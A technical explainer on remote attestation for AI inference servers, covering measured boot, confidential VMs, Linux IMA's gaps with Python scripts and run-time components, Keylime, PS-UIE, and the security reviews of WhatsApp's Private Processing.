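# Attestation gaps when AI systems load plugins, adapters and tools after start-up

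## How a machine proves what it runs, and how a component escapes the proof

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it runs. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software and stores the hashes where later software cannot alter them. On request, it sends the hashes in a signed statement, and the distant party compares them with the values it expects. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, gives the example of a bank's server that deals only with machines known to be in a good state. In another of its examples, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device that passes the check. Hosted AI services use attestation to assure customers that the data centre's staff cannot read their prompts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026),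 a survey, lists NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil and Venice among the companies that already run such services in production.

Attestation fits AI systems awkwardly because they keep loading components after start-up. A server may fetch its model's weights after it starts, add a customer's adapter an hour later, and read a new tool's description from another company's machine mid-conversation. A load path is any route by which code, weights, configuration or instructions enter a running system. The system's main checks and measurements are usually on the load path it follows at start-up, and every other route is a secondary load path. If something enters by a secondary load path without being hashed, the signed statement stays valid but no longer describes the whole system. This difference between what the attestation covers and what the system uses is an attestation gap.

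### Hashes, registers and the extension rule

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Changing even one character of the input produces a very different digest. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so anyone who knows the genuine file's digest can use it to check whether another file is an exact copy.

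A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a component, recorded where software that loads later cannot alter it. A compromised operating system can hash a legitimate file and report that hash while it runs something else, so the recording has to begin below the operating system, in the hardware root of trust. This is usually a security chip or a protected part of the processor, together with start-up code in read-only memory. Nothing measures the root of trust itself. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them.

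Measured boot works upwards from that root in stages, each measuring the next before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a BIOS in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader, which cannot change what the BIOS recorded about it, then measures and starts the operating system's kernel. The kernel could measure an application in the same way, but only if somebody has built it to do so, and the chain ends at the first stage that does not measure what it starts.

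A machine may load hundreds of components and has only a handful of protected registers. It therefore folds every new digest into a register that already holds the earlier ones:

new register = H(old register, H(component))

Here H is the hash function. Phala, which hosts confidential workloads, documents the rule in this form for one of the registers on Intel processors, with SHA-384 as the hash. On a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip found in most PCs, the operation is called "extend". Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that it runs in one direction only, so nobody can take a measurement out again.

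The toy hash h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101 illustrates the rule with small numbers. Here x is the old register value, y is the digest of the new component, and the register starts at 0.

| Event | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 |
| Component with digest 12, measured | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Component with digest 30, measured | 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, less 101 | 13 |
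| Component with digest 5, measured | 7 × 13 + 5 = 96 | 96 |
| The same third component by an unmeasured path | none | 13 |

If the machine measures the third component, the register changes from 13 to 96, and a verifier that expects 13 will detect the change. If the component loads by an unmeasured path, the register still holds 13 and the verifier cannot detect the component from it. This takes no forged signature or broken hash, because the register accurately records the two measured components and omits the third.

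The register also depends on order, so measuring the same two components in reverse leaves it at 20. The toy hash has a weakness that a real hash lacks. When the register is at 96, an attacker can bring it back to 13 by measuring one more component with digest 48, which hides the intruding component after it has been measured. Finding such a component is impractical with SHA-384, so it is easier for an attacker to load a component without having it measured.

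The rule also gives honest engineers a reason to leave some things unmeasured. The verifier has to know the right value in advance, and a register that records everything a busy server loads will hold a different value every day. The open-source firmware coreboot faced a small-scale version of this problem. Its *Measured Boot* describes a separate register for data that changes at run time, so that the main register's value can still be calculated in advance. A log of the individual measurements also helps, because the verifier can recompute the register from the log, confirm that the two match, and then judge each entry separately. But a component that was never measured into the register will also be missing from an accurate log.

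### From the launch digest to a fresh quote

Hosted AI services mostly attest a virtual machine instead of a whole physical computer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area. The machine's operator cannot read the TEE's memory, and others can check its launch state by attestation. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when language models answered requests on well-configured machines, but by 30 to 40% with unadapted software.

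The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, has to set up the CVM even though the CVM's owner does not trust it. AMD addresses this by measuring the result. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), the processor's security unit extends a launch digest with each page of the guest's initial memory and with data about that page. This is the same extension rule, with memory pages as the components. If the hypervisor loads an altered page, the digest will be different.

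Whoever builds the product decides what those pages contain. In Contrast, a product for running containers confidentially, the launch digest covers the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Even at launch, AMD's measurement omits the contents of one page, a table of processor features that the guest receives from the hypervisor. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the security unit instead checks the table against a policy, and the guest's owner can add checks of their own.

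Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), has one register for the state at launch and four more that software can extend later. Since version 6.16 (2025), the Linux kernel has exposed these registers to programs in the guest as files. The launch register is read-only, and writing to any of the others extends that register. The hardware can therefore hold measurements of components loaded at run time, but a program in the guest has to hash each component and write the digest.

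To report its registers, a TDX guest first obtains a local report that only the same machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, verifies this report and converts it into a quote, a signed statement that a remote party can check. The Linux kernel's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes both steps, as well as a 64-byte field that the guest can fill with any data. This field usually holds a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. A signed quote containing the nonce must have been made after the verifier's request, so an impostor cannot reuse an old quote. The field can also carry the digest of an encryption key, as it does in Edgeless Systems' product. This ties the quote to the connection, so the client can confirm that its traffic ends inside the attested machine and not at another machine relaying the quote.

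A nonce establishes when a quote was signed, but not when the machine took the measurements in it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the values at boot, long before signing them, and that its state may change immediately after it produces the evidence. A client can therefore receive a quote signed a second ago that contains a month-old measurement.

The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier applies a policy and checks the evidence against reference values, which are known good measurements. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by sending a prompt or releasing a key. One organisation can play several of these roles, but when the verifier and relying party are separate, the verifier may report only a yes or no. A relying party that receives only a "yes" cannot tell which components the check covered.

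Reference values also need a source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, recommends that all parties be able to audit the source code and that the build be reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and compare the result with the published one. Clients can also check a component's hash against a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of released components. If clients refuse any software whose hash is missing from the log, an operator cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a public entry. Somebody still has to inspect that version, because the log only shows that it was released.

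### What the proof assumes about the hardware maker

The verifier checks a quote against a chain of certificates that ends with the manufacturer. Powell explains that an AMD processor derives its signing key from a secret of its own and the version numbers of its firmware, and that AMD certifies this key. A verifier who accepts the signature trusts that AMD put the right secret into the chip, kept its own certifying keys safe, and built hardware that measures what AMD describes. If any of this fails, the quote may be worthless even though it passes the check. The risks Pattern Labs and Anthropic list include a stolen signing key, which an attacker could use to forge attestations, and a malicious component planted at the vendor.

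Outsiders can verify only part of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, found that NVIDIA has published some of the source code, but that most of the relevant elements are inside the chip or available only as compiled programs. Protection also varies by GPU generation. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025); the next generation encrypts both.

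The Linux kernel documentation presents TDX as protection against the host and against physical attacks, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that a TEE's design does not make it secure against a physical attacker, so a customer must judge the machine's surroundings separately. The survey's caution is the better guide for a relying party, because a software measurement does not show who has access to the room.

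A GPU adds a second attester. Intel advises against relying on GPU evidence alone, because trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE, which manages the data sent to the GPU. The two sets of evidence must also be linked, or an attacker could pair a genuine report from a sound GPU with an unrelated virtual machine.

### Four claims behind the word "verified"

When an operator tells a customer that an adapter file on its server is "verified", the operator may mean that somebody signed the file, that the platform measured it, that the measured file is the one in use, or that the component behaves well.

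A signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain bytes at some moment. It remains valid even if the approver later discovers a flaw, and it does not show that any machine loaded the file. AMD's launch procedure checks signature and measurement separately. The guest's owner may supply a signed block containing the digest the guest should have. As Powell describes it, the firmware checks the block's signature, compares the digest with the one it computed from memory, and blocks the launch if either check fails.

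Measurement records a hostile file's digest in the register just as it does a safe one's. To refuse the file, a verifier must compare that digest with a list of acceptable values. The list must also be kept current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone runs a retired program with a known flaw, whose measurement still matches an entry that the key server never removed from its list.

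The file a program measures may not be the one it uses. The program may hash a file on disk and then reopen it to load it, and somebody may have replaced the file in between. Or it may check one copy and load another from a cache. The interval between a check and use, when something can change, is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program can close the gap by hashing the exact bytes it will use, in memory that nobody else can write to. The same gap exists for a whole machine, because its state can change after it produces a quote.

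Attestation does not show that code behaves well. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable code in the inference server, or an application that logs what users send. A bug in attested code can also let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE without changing any measured file. This limit is greater for a model, because a digest identifies the weights exactly but does not show how the model will answer.

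### What arrives after launch

AI systems load several kinds of components after start-up. Model code is code, usually Python, that comes with a model's weights in a repository and defines an architecture the server does not already support. The server imports this code and runs it with the server's privileges. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Most adapters use LoRA, which adds a compact correction to the model's large weight matrices. A plugin is a package of code that a host program finds and loads to gain a function, such as support for a new type of model.

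Agents, systems in which a model acts through other software, use skills and tools. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search. The model works from the tool's definition (its name, description and input format), and the tool itself often runs on somebody else's computer. Instructions and tool definitions are ordinary text, so a scheme that hashes only programs does not cover them, though they can change what an agent does as much as a program can.

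NVIDIA's published design for a GPU inference service, which runs trained models on request, shows which components attestation usually covers. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the measured image holds the inference server, the attestation client, start-up logic, GPU libraries, and a few parts for certificates and health checks. A change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server or any policy-relevant configuration changes the measurements. The model weights may be stored in the image as encrypted files, but the server may also mount them from storage or fetch them after boot.

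The model weights load after the initial measurement, and a decryption key links them to it. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the guest returns evidence about the processor, GPU and guest software, tied to that nonce. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. If they match, a key server releases the model key into the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the service then opens for traffic.

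This arrangement protects the model's owner, since only an approved program can read the weights, but the customer learns less from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the measured program be a generic loader, so that one program can serve many models. The program's measurement alone therefore does not identify the model, and whoever holds the model key could encrypt different weights for the same loader without changing the launch digest. The GPU's evidence does not identify the model either. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists driver and firmware versions, whether their measurements match the reference values, whether the nonce matches, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It has no entry for a model, an adapter or a tool.

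A component can run inside the protected memory and still not be covered by the proof. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access readable weights or prompts to be within the attested boundary. A plugin that the server downloads on the third day meets that requirement in one sense, because it runs in the CVM and the host cannot read its memory. But the plugin can read the customers' prompts, and no launch measurement includes it.

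Designers can include such a plugin in the proof in two ways. A program in the guest can measure the plugin when it arrives and extend a run-time register, and Linux has a facility that does this for files as programs open them. Alternatively, the measured image can contain a loader that refuses any component whose digest is not on a fixed list. A verifier who knows the loader's source code and measurement can then work out which components the machine could have loaded since the image was measured, without a new measurement of each one. This works only if the machine has no other way to load components.

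## Linux file measurement and code that arrives through an interpreter

Measured boot usually ends once the Linux kernel is running, and almost everything that turns a machine into an AI server loads after that. In 2009 the kernel's developers added the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which continues the measurements by hashing files as programs run or open them, so it can measure a plugin that arrives days after start-up. IMA covers compiled programs well, but AI servers are largely Python programs, which it covers less well because the kernel never runs Python code itself.

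### How IMA measures a file

IMA adds hooks to the kernel functions that start a program, map a file into memory as executable code, load a kernel module or open a file for reading. A hook is a point at which the kernel runs some extra code before it carries on. When a program reaches one of these hooks, the following happens:

1. IMA compares the operation with its policy, a list of rules for which files to measure. If no rule applies, the operation goes ahead unrecorded.
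2. IMA reads the whole file and hashes it, unless it has measured the file before and has detected no change since.
3. IMA adds an entry with the file's path and hash to a measurement log.
4. IMA extends a register in the TPM, normally number 10, with a hash of that entry.
5. The kernel runs, maps or opens the file.

The log's first entry summarises the boot-time registers, linking the log to the measured boot before it. A remote verifier checks the log against a signed quote of register 10 and then assesses each file's hash.

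How much the verifier learns depends on the policy. *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes a built-in policy that measures kernel modules, every program that runs, every file that a program maps as executable code, and every file that root opens for reading. Policies usually exclude some file systems, including temporary ones that exist only in memory. If a server downloads a component to an excluded file system, the log has no entry for it.

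IMA's other function, appraisal, can also block a file. It compares the file's hash with a reference value in the file's attributes and refuses access if the two differ. The reference can be a plain hash or a signature. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, enforcement mode updates the stored hash after a program writes to a new or existing file. A component downloaded after start-up can therefore get a matching hash as soon as the server saves it. A signature prevents this as long as the signing key stays off the machine.

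The hashing need not slow the system much. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown when compiling a Linux kernel as the root user while IMA measured every program that ran and every file that root read. The researchers chose this as an unrealistically heavy load.

### Why Python source can go unmeasured

When a Python server starts, the kernel runs the Python interpreter, a compiled program, and IMA measures it. IMA also measures the compiled libraries that do most of the arithmetic, because the interpreter maps them into memory as executable code. However, the interpreter opens Python source files as text and carries out the instructions in them, so the kernel handles them like any other data that a program reads. Yet these files determine which model the server loads, what it logs and where it sends its output.

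While testing remote attestation, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, found that whether IMA measures a script depends on how the script starts. Wang (2025) reported this on the mailing list for the kernel's integrity features. If a user runs the script directly, the kernel reads the interpreter's name from the first line and starts that interpreter, and IMA measures the script as a program. If the user instead starts the interpreter and passes the script's name as an argument, IMA measures only the interpreter, so a verifier would receive the same log for the genuine script and an altered one.

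A thread on the Python developers' forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, lists two more uncovered routes: imported modules, and code that a user types in or passes on the command line. For a server, imports matter most because the start-up script may be only a few lines long and import nearly everything else. Python code that a server fetches from a model repository also enters by import.

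The table shows what IMA logs under a policy that measures programs and executable mappings but not ordinary reads. The last column assumes the interpreter uses the kernel's newer check, which the next part explains.

| How the code enters | IMA log with an ordinary interpreter | IMA log with a cooperating interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| User runs a script directly | Interpreter and script | Interpreter and script |
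| User passes the script to the interpreter | Interpreter only | Interpreter and script |
| Script imports a Python module | Interpreter only | Module too, if the interpreter checks imports |
| User types code at a prompt | Interpreter only | Interpreter only, but it can refuse the code |
| Python loads a compiled library | Interpreter and library | Interpreter and library |

A policy that also measures ordinary reads would close most of this attestation gap. The built-in policy already measures root's reads, so it logs a Python server's source files only if the server runs as root. Wang suspected that measuring every read would be unmanageable and unbearably slow. The 2019 compilation test counts against the concern about speed, at least for files of ordinary size. Manageability is the more serious problem, because IMA cannot distinguish a Python module from a cache or a customer's upload,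 and the log would fill with hashes that no verifier could predict.

### The kernel's remedy and the interpreter's part in it

The kernel cannot distinguish the files an interpreter will run as code from those it will only read as data. Linux 6.14, released in 2025, therefore lets an interpreter check a file with the kernel before running it. The interpreter calls execveat, a system call that normally starts a program, with the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK. The kernel then runs its usual checks for executing the file and returns the result without executing it. An accompanying change made IMA treat this call like a program start, so that it measures or appraises the script.

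The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) says that interpreters should check every file they would treat as executable code, including libraries and other dependencies. They should pass the kernel the file they have already opened, not its path, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and its use.

Two settings on each process determine how the interpreter should act on the result of the check. SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE means the interpreter should refuse any file that fails. SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE means it should refuse code that a user types in or supplies as a command-line snippet. Code from standard input, which can carry data from another program, is acceptable only if the stream is backed by a file and that file passes the check. Both settings are off by default. An interpreter should still run the check when they are off and ignore the result,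 so that administrators can see in the audit records what a stricter setting would block. The documentation recommends turning both on for system services that should run only trusted scripts, a description that fits an inference server.

The kernel cannot force an interpreter to make the call that checks a file. An unmodified interpreter opens the file and reads it, as any program may. The settings are advisory, so an interpreter can ignore them.

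Adoption has gone much further in the kernel than in the interpreters. The developers of openEuler, a Linux distribution, prepared patches to bring the check and the IMA change to their older 5.10 kernel (*Script execution control*). The kernel's own example of an interpreter that makes the check is a toy. The person who raised the matter on the Python forum had looked for progress in other interpreters and found only an open request for Perl. The reply was that adding the checks to the standard Python interpreter was not "on the table", because users would expect complete protection and the project lacked the staff to promise it. An operator in 2026 therefore cannot assume that a stock Python makes the check.

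The forum reply suggested a workable alternative using Python's audit hooks, which are functions that the interpreter calls at security-relevant moments such as an import. An operator can build an interpreter that registers a checking function before it starts any script. The kernel documentation also allows for interpreters that are built for a fixed container image and always enforce the check, whatever the settings. Such patching is practical, as the hardened Linux system CLIP OS used the original form of this mechanism for more than a decade, with changes to Python, Perl and Bash among others. For attestation, such a build acts as the measured loader described in the previous section, which refuses unlisted components, as long as no stock interpreter is left on the machine. The operator also has to maintain the build.

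### When the content changes after the hash

Even a cooperating interpreter leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. When a user runs a script directly, the kernel prevents other programs from opening it for writing in the meantime, but it provides no such lock when an interpreter checks a script with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag and then reads it. Mickaël Salaün, who developed the flag, proposed adding a lock in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (2025). Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, rejected the proposal, saying the work belonged in the applications.

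Sassu (2025), an IMA developer who joined the discussion, thought IMA could handle most of the problem by itself. If somebody opens a measured file for writing while another program is reading it, IMA logs a "violation", so a verifier can see that the recorded hash may be wrong. But IMA skips this test when a program starts because it relies on the kernel's lock. The new flag uses the same hook for scripts, which have no lock. A script already open for writing when the interpreter checked it could therefore change afterwards without a violation in the log. Sassu proposed running the test on that hook too. This would help only with measurement, since IMA does not report violations for appraisal.

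Bohling and colleagues had already shown a more basic form of the problem that also affects compiled programs. IMA reads a whole file to hash it, and Linux normally runs the program from the copy that remains in memory. If memory is short, Linux discards parts of that copy and later rereads them from the disk, but IMA does not hash them again. A malicious disk can therefore supply the genuine file for the first read and an altered one afterwards. IMA does not log a violation, because no program on the machine has written to the file.

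The researchers simulated such a disk by modifying QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Their test machine had 512 MiB of memory and ran IMA with appraisal switched on. A 1 MiB program that ran immediately was safe because all of it stayed in memory. A 768 MiB program did not fit in memory, and the disk changed 201,202 of the program's 201,216 memory pages. IMA accepted the program and kept the original hash.

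Few programs are larger than the machine's memory, so the researchers also tried smaller ones that waited two minutes while other work used up memory. With a 64 MiB program, none of the code changed when the other work took 1 MiB, and about 64% changed when it took 256 MiB. They then ran a 1 MiB program twice and cleared the cached copy in between. On the second run the disk replaced all the target data, and again IMA did not detect the change.

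Bohling and colleagues acknowledged that IMA's original design did not consider a malicious disk, and they expected small industrial controllers to be most at risk. But in a CVM, the disk usually belongs to the untrusted host, whose operator already controls the software that handles the guest's disk reads, so the attack needs no modified hardware. AI servers also commonly store large files. If an IMA policy covers the model weights, and the weights exceed the memory available for cached files, later reads will go back to the disk.

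The remedy is to check data every time it is read from the disk. Two Linux features do this with a tree of hashes, usually with one hash for each 4,096-byte block. fs-verity protects individual files, and dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk. The kernel verifies each block as it reads it, so a changed block fails even if the disk returned the correct data the first time. Bohling and colleagues also recommended encryption with built-in authentication, because a disk that lacks the key cannot produce valid altered data. When they wrote, kernel developers were still discussing how to combine IMA with fs-verity. Since Linux 5.19, released in 2022, IMA can record or appraise a file's fs-verity hash. The IMA policy has to enable this, so a machine with an older policy still hashes each file once and then trusts the disk.

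### Other code the log can miss

Some code never exists as a file that IMA could hash. Bohling and colleagues name two such "measurement gaps". One is eBPF, which lets software outside the kernel load small programs into it, for instance to monitor network traffic. The other is code read from standard input.

Machine code can also appear in memory without coming from a file. A just-in-time compiler legitimately generates such code while a program runs, and an attacker who has taken over a process can do the same. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in computer games, treats this code as out of scope because IMA measures files when programs invoke them and does not measure later changes to memory. A process may therefore be running code that the log does not record.

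A subtler gap arises because IMA logs each version of a file only once. In Wang's test of an update, IMA logged a vulnerable version of a program, then the corrected version at the same path. When the old version returned to that path and ran again, IMA added no third entry. If the two versions have digests 12 and 30 in the previous section's toy hash, the register stands at 13 whichever one is now running. A verifier can tell which versions have run since the machine started, but not which one is in use.

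Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that developers had discussed making IMA measure files again after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code. Restarting the machine clears the log but interrupts the service. A verifier can also treat any entry for a withdrawn version as a failure until the next restart, which is safe but will reject machines that have updated correctly.

Extensions of IMA include versions for containers and a tool by Eckel and colleagues that measures text files IMA misses. *PDRIMA* (2025), which presents a design for a different kind of trusted execution environment, surveys this work and reports that all of these extensions still depend on a sound kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can stop IMA from measuring anything further, although the TPM will preserve earlier entries.

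### Keylime: false alarms and missed detections

An IMA log is useful only if somebody checks it. Keylime is an open-source system that does this remotely for many machines. An agent on each machine sends the log with a signed quote from the TPM. A registrar confirms beforehand that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM. The verifier checks this evidence at intervals against a policy that lists the acceptable file hashes. If a machine fails the check, Keylime can revoke the keys that the machine uses for its network or disks. In the 2019 bare-metal cloud study, the verifier detected policy violations in under a second.

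Keylime misses any file that IMA does not measure. When *Attestation Security*, a guide to Keylime's design, was written, Keylime could attest only the boot log, the IMA log and the TPM's registers. It cannot detect a Python module that never reached the IMA log, however often the verifier checks.

Ruffin and colleagues tested Keylime in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025). *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that honest machines failed attestation when unexpected operating system updates changed files before the policy listed their new hashes, and that the study also identified five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. The researchers reduced these problems by generating policies dynamically, but the approach still needs constant online monitoring.

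False alarms can lead to missed detections. An administrator who receives too many false alarms can configure Keylime to ignore the directories that cause them. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* documents a list of excluded paths for which the verifier does not try to match hashes. Wang found that such an exclusion can also affect programs outside the excluded directory. If a program first runs from an ignored directory, IMA logs it there and Keylime ignores the entry. If the program later moves elsewhere in the same file system, IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry, so Keylime never evaluates it. An administrator of an AI server whose Python packages change every week would face the same pressure to exclude directories. Generating the policy from the packages before they reach the server is safer because Keylime still checks the directory.

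### PS-UIE: a check outside the guest's kernel

IMA runs inside the kernel, so its results are only as trustworthy as the kernel. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves the measurement and the decision out of the kernel for CVMs on AMD processors, which offer four privilege levels within a single CVM. The guest's Linux kernel runs at the second level, and a small monitor runs at the first, where it can read the kernel's memory but the kernel cannot alter the monitor's.

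The kernel still has to detect when a program tries to run code. Mao and Chang added hooks for three events: starting a program, mapping a file as executable code, and making non-executable memory executable. At each event, the kernel pauses and sends a request to the monitor. The monitor reads the code from memory, hashes it and looks up the hash in its policy, together with the type of event and the role of the file. It then returns a decision to allow or deny, which the kernel enforces. By default, PS-UIE doesn't let programs make memory executable if no file backs it. This is stricter than IMA and could prevent some just-in-time compilers from working.

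The monitor accepts a policy only if a trusted third party has signed it, and a version counter stops the host from reinstating an old one. During a trial stage before the first policy, the monitor records what runs without blocking anything. The third party checks that record and ties the policy to it, so the monitor will not install the policy on a machine that started differently.

The monitor also keeps its own log of each measurement, decision and policy change. It extends register 16 of a virtual TPM with the hash of each entry. The virtual TPM is a software version of the chip that runs at the same protected level as the monitor. A customer can check the log against a signed quote of the register, as with IMA's log.

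Mao and Chang built a prototype and measured how long each operation took relative to an unmodified system. A value of 2 means twice as long.

| Operation | Enforcement | Enforcement with early rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a 4 KB program | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Starting a 1 MB program | 9.19 | 8.49 |
| Loading one shared library | 1.71 to 3.29 | 1.22 to 1.98 |
| Loading 16 shared libraries | 2.54 to 2.60 | 1.30 to 1.33 |

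With early rejection, the kernel can refuse a file that is certainly not in the policy without calling the monitor, but it cannot approve a file this way. The lower figures for shared libraries therefore apply to refused files, and the middle column shows the overhead to expect when a server loads permitted libraries. This overhead comes from loading libraries, not answering requests, so it would have little effect on a server that loads its libraries once and then runs for weeks. However, the tests stopped at 1 MB, and the compiled libraries of AI frameworks can be hundreds of times larger. Since the overhead of starting a program grew with its size, start-up could become noticeably slower.

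Mao and Chang evaluate security by reasoning about the design, without attacking the prototype, and they assume that the kernel's hooks reliably send their requests. The monitor does not rely on the kernel to assess a file, but it does rely on the kernel to report the event and enforce the decision. PS-UIE therefore protects the policy, the hashing and the existing evidence from the kernel, but a compromised kernel could still run a program without reporting it, leaving the monitor's log intact but incomplete. A related design, VMPL-KMI, uses the same privileged level to check kernel modules, which would make the kernel harder to compromise.

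PS-UIE also leaves Python source unchecked. The "program interpreters" on its list of covered files are the loaders that prepare compiled programs to run, not language interpreters such as Python. On an AI server, PS-UIE would verify the Python executable and the compiled libraries, but it would treat an altered Python module as data and not check it. The two approaches could be combined, with PS-UIE restricting the machine to one approved build of Python and that build refusing any module that fails the build's own check.

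## WhatsApp's Private Processing: unmeasured inputs and components loaded after boot

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them on its servers. This makes AI features hard to offer, because a model that summarises unread messages needs the readable text, and larger models need more computing power than a phone has. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the models on its servers inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs) that its staff should not be able to read. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how these machines load containers, models and prompts after the launch measurement and add proofs for them to every attestation. Two security companies reviewed an earlier version of the system before release, and one found that the host could supply inputs that changed what a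 machine ran without changing its attestation.

### How a message reaches the model

Private Processing began with message summaries and writing suggestions. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to an AI assistant, now uses it too, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the steps of a session. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. Without that address, a dishonest insider cannot easily pick out one person's messages and send them to a machine the insider has tampered with. Finally, the phone opens an encrypted connection that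 ends inside a CVM. It checks the CVM's attestation while setting up the connection and sends no messages if the check fails.

This first CVM, the orchestrator, passes the messages to a second CVM, the predictor, which runs the language model on a GPU. In the version the companies reviewed, a third CVM then checked whether the summary met Meta's standards. The processors use AMD's SEV-SNP, and the GPUs are NVIDIA H100s in confidential mode. The phone directly verifies only the orchestrator, which verifies the other CVMs before sending them anything.

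### What the reviewers examined

Trail of Bits reviewed the service in February 2025 (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). The reviewers assumed that Meta insiders with physical access to the servers might attack the system. They had the source code and could run the CVMs with modified hypervisors and altered disks. They found 28 issues and later checked Meta's fixes.

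| Outcome after Meta's fixes | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Issues found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

In April 2026 Trail of Bits published its own account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. It says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the table shows that two of the high-severity issues were only partly resolved. Outsiders still could not rebuild the CVM images from public source code, and an attestation still did not fully establish that the processor was one of Meta's own.

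NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a separate review in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development.

### Two inputs outside the measurement

An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts, such as the address of a logging server. Some variables also affect how the operating system loads the program and can cause an extra library to be loaded first.

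The host gave each CVM a disk of configuration files, certificates and log proofs. During start-up, a service running as root read its environment variables from one of these files. The launch digest did not cover the disk, and nothing validated the variables. Hess and colleagues concluded that an insider who controlled the host could have used the variables to run other code inside the CVM. That code could have read users' messages while the attestation still matched the published values.

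Meta fixed this by validating the input. The CVM now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and each value is limited to 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. According to Trail of Bits' 2026 account, the CVM also explicitly checks for dangerous variables.

The other unmeasured input was a set of ACPI tables, which describe the machine's devices and how to use them. An operating system reads these tables at start-up. They can also contain small programs that the operating system runs, and these programs can read and write the machine's memory. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the tables, but a CVM is supposed to be protected from the hypervisor. AMD's launch digest did not cover the tables because they were not part of the guest's initial memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed in a test that a table they had created could write to the CVM's memory.

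Meta extended the measurement to cover the tables that the hypervisor supplies. It replaced the bootloader with one based on stage0, part of Google's open-source Project Oak, and included the tables' expected digest in the material that the launch digest covers. The bootloader hashes the tables it receives and compares the result with the expected digest. If an insider alters the tables, the comparison fails. If the insider also alters the expected digest to match, the launch digest changes and the client rejects the machine. AMD had recommended recording the tables in a virtual TPM, similar to the one that holds the PS-UIE log described in the previous section.

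The two fixes give a client different assurances. The launch digest now identifies the exact hardware tables, but for the environment variables it identifies only the code that filters them. A reviewer has to read the filter and judge whether any permitted value could do harm. Two CVMs with different settings still have the same launch digest, so Meta can change a setting without publishing a new image, whereas new hardware tables need a new launch digest. Hess and colleagues also advised Meta to publish the tables, because a digest does not show an outsider what the tables do.

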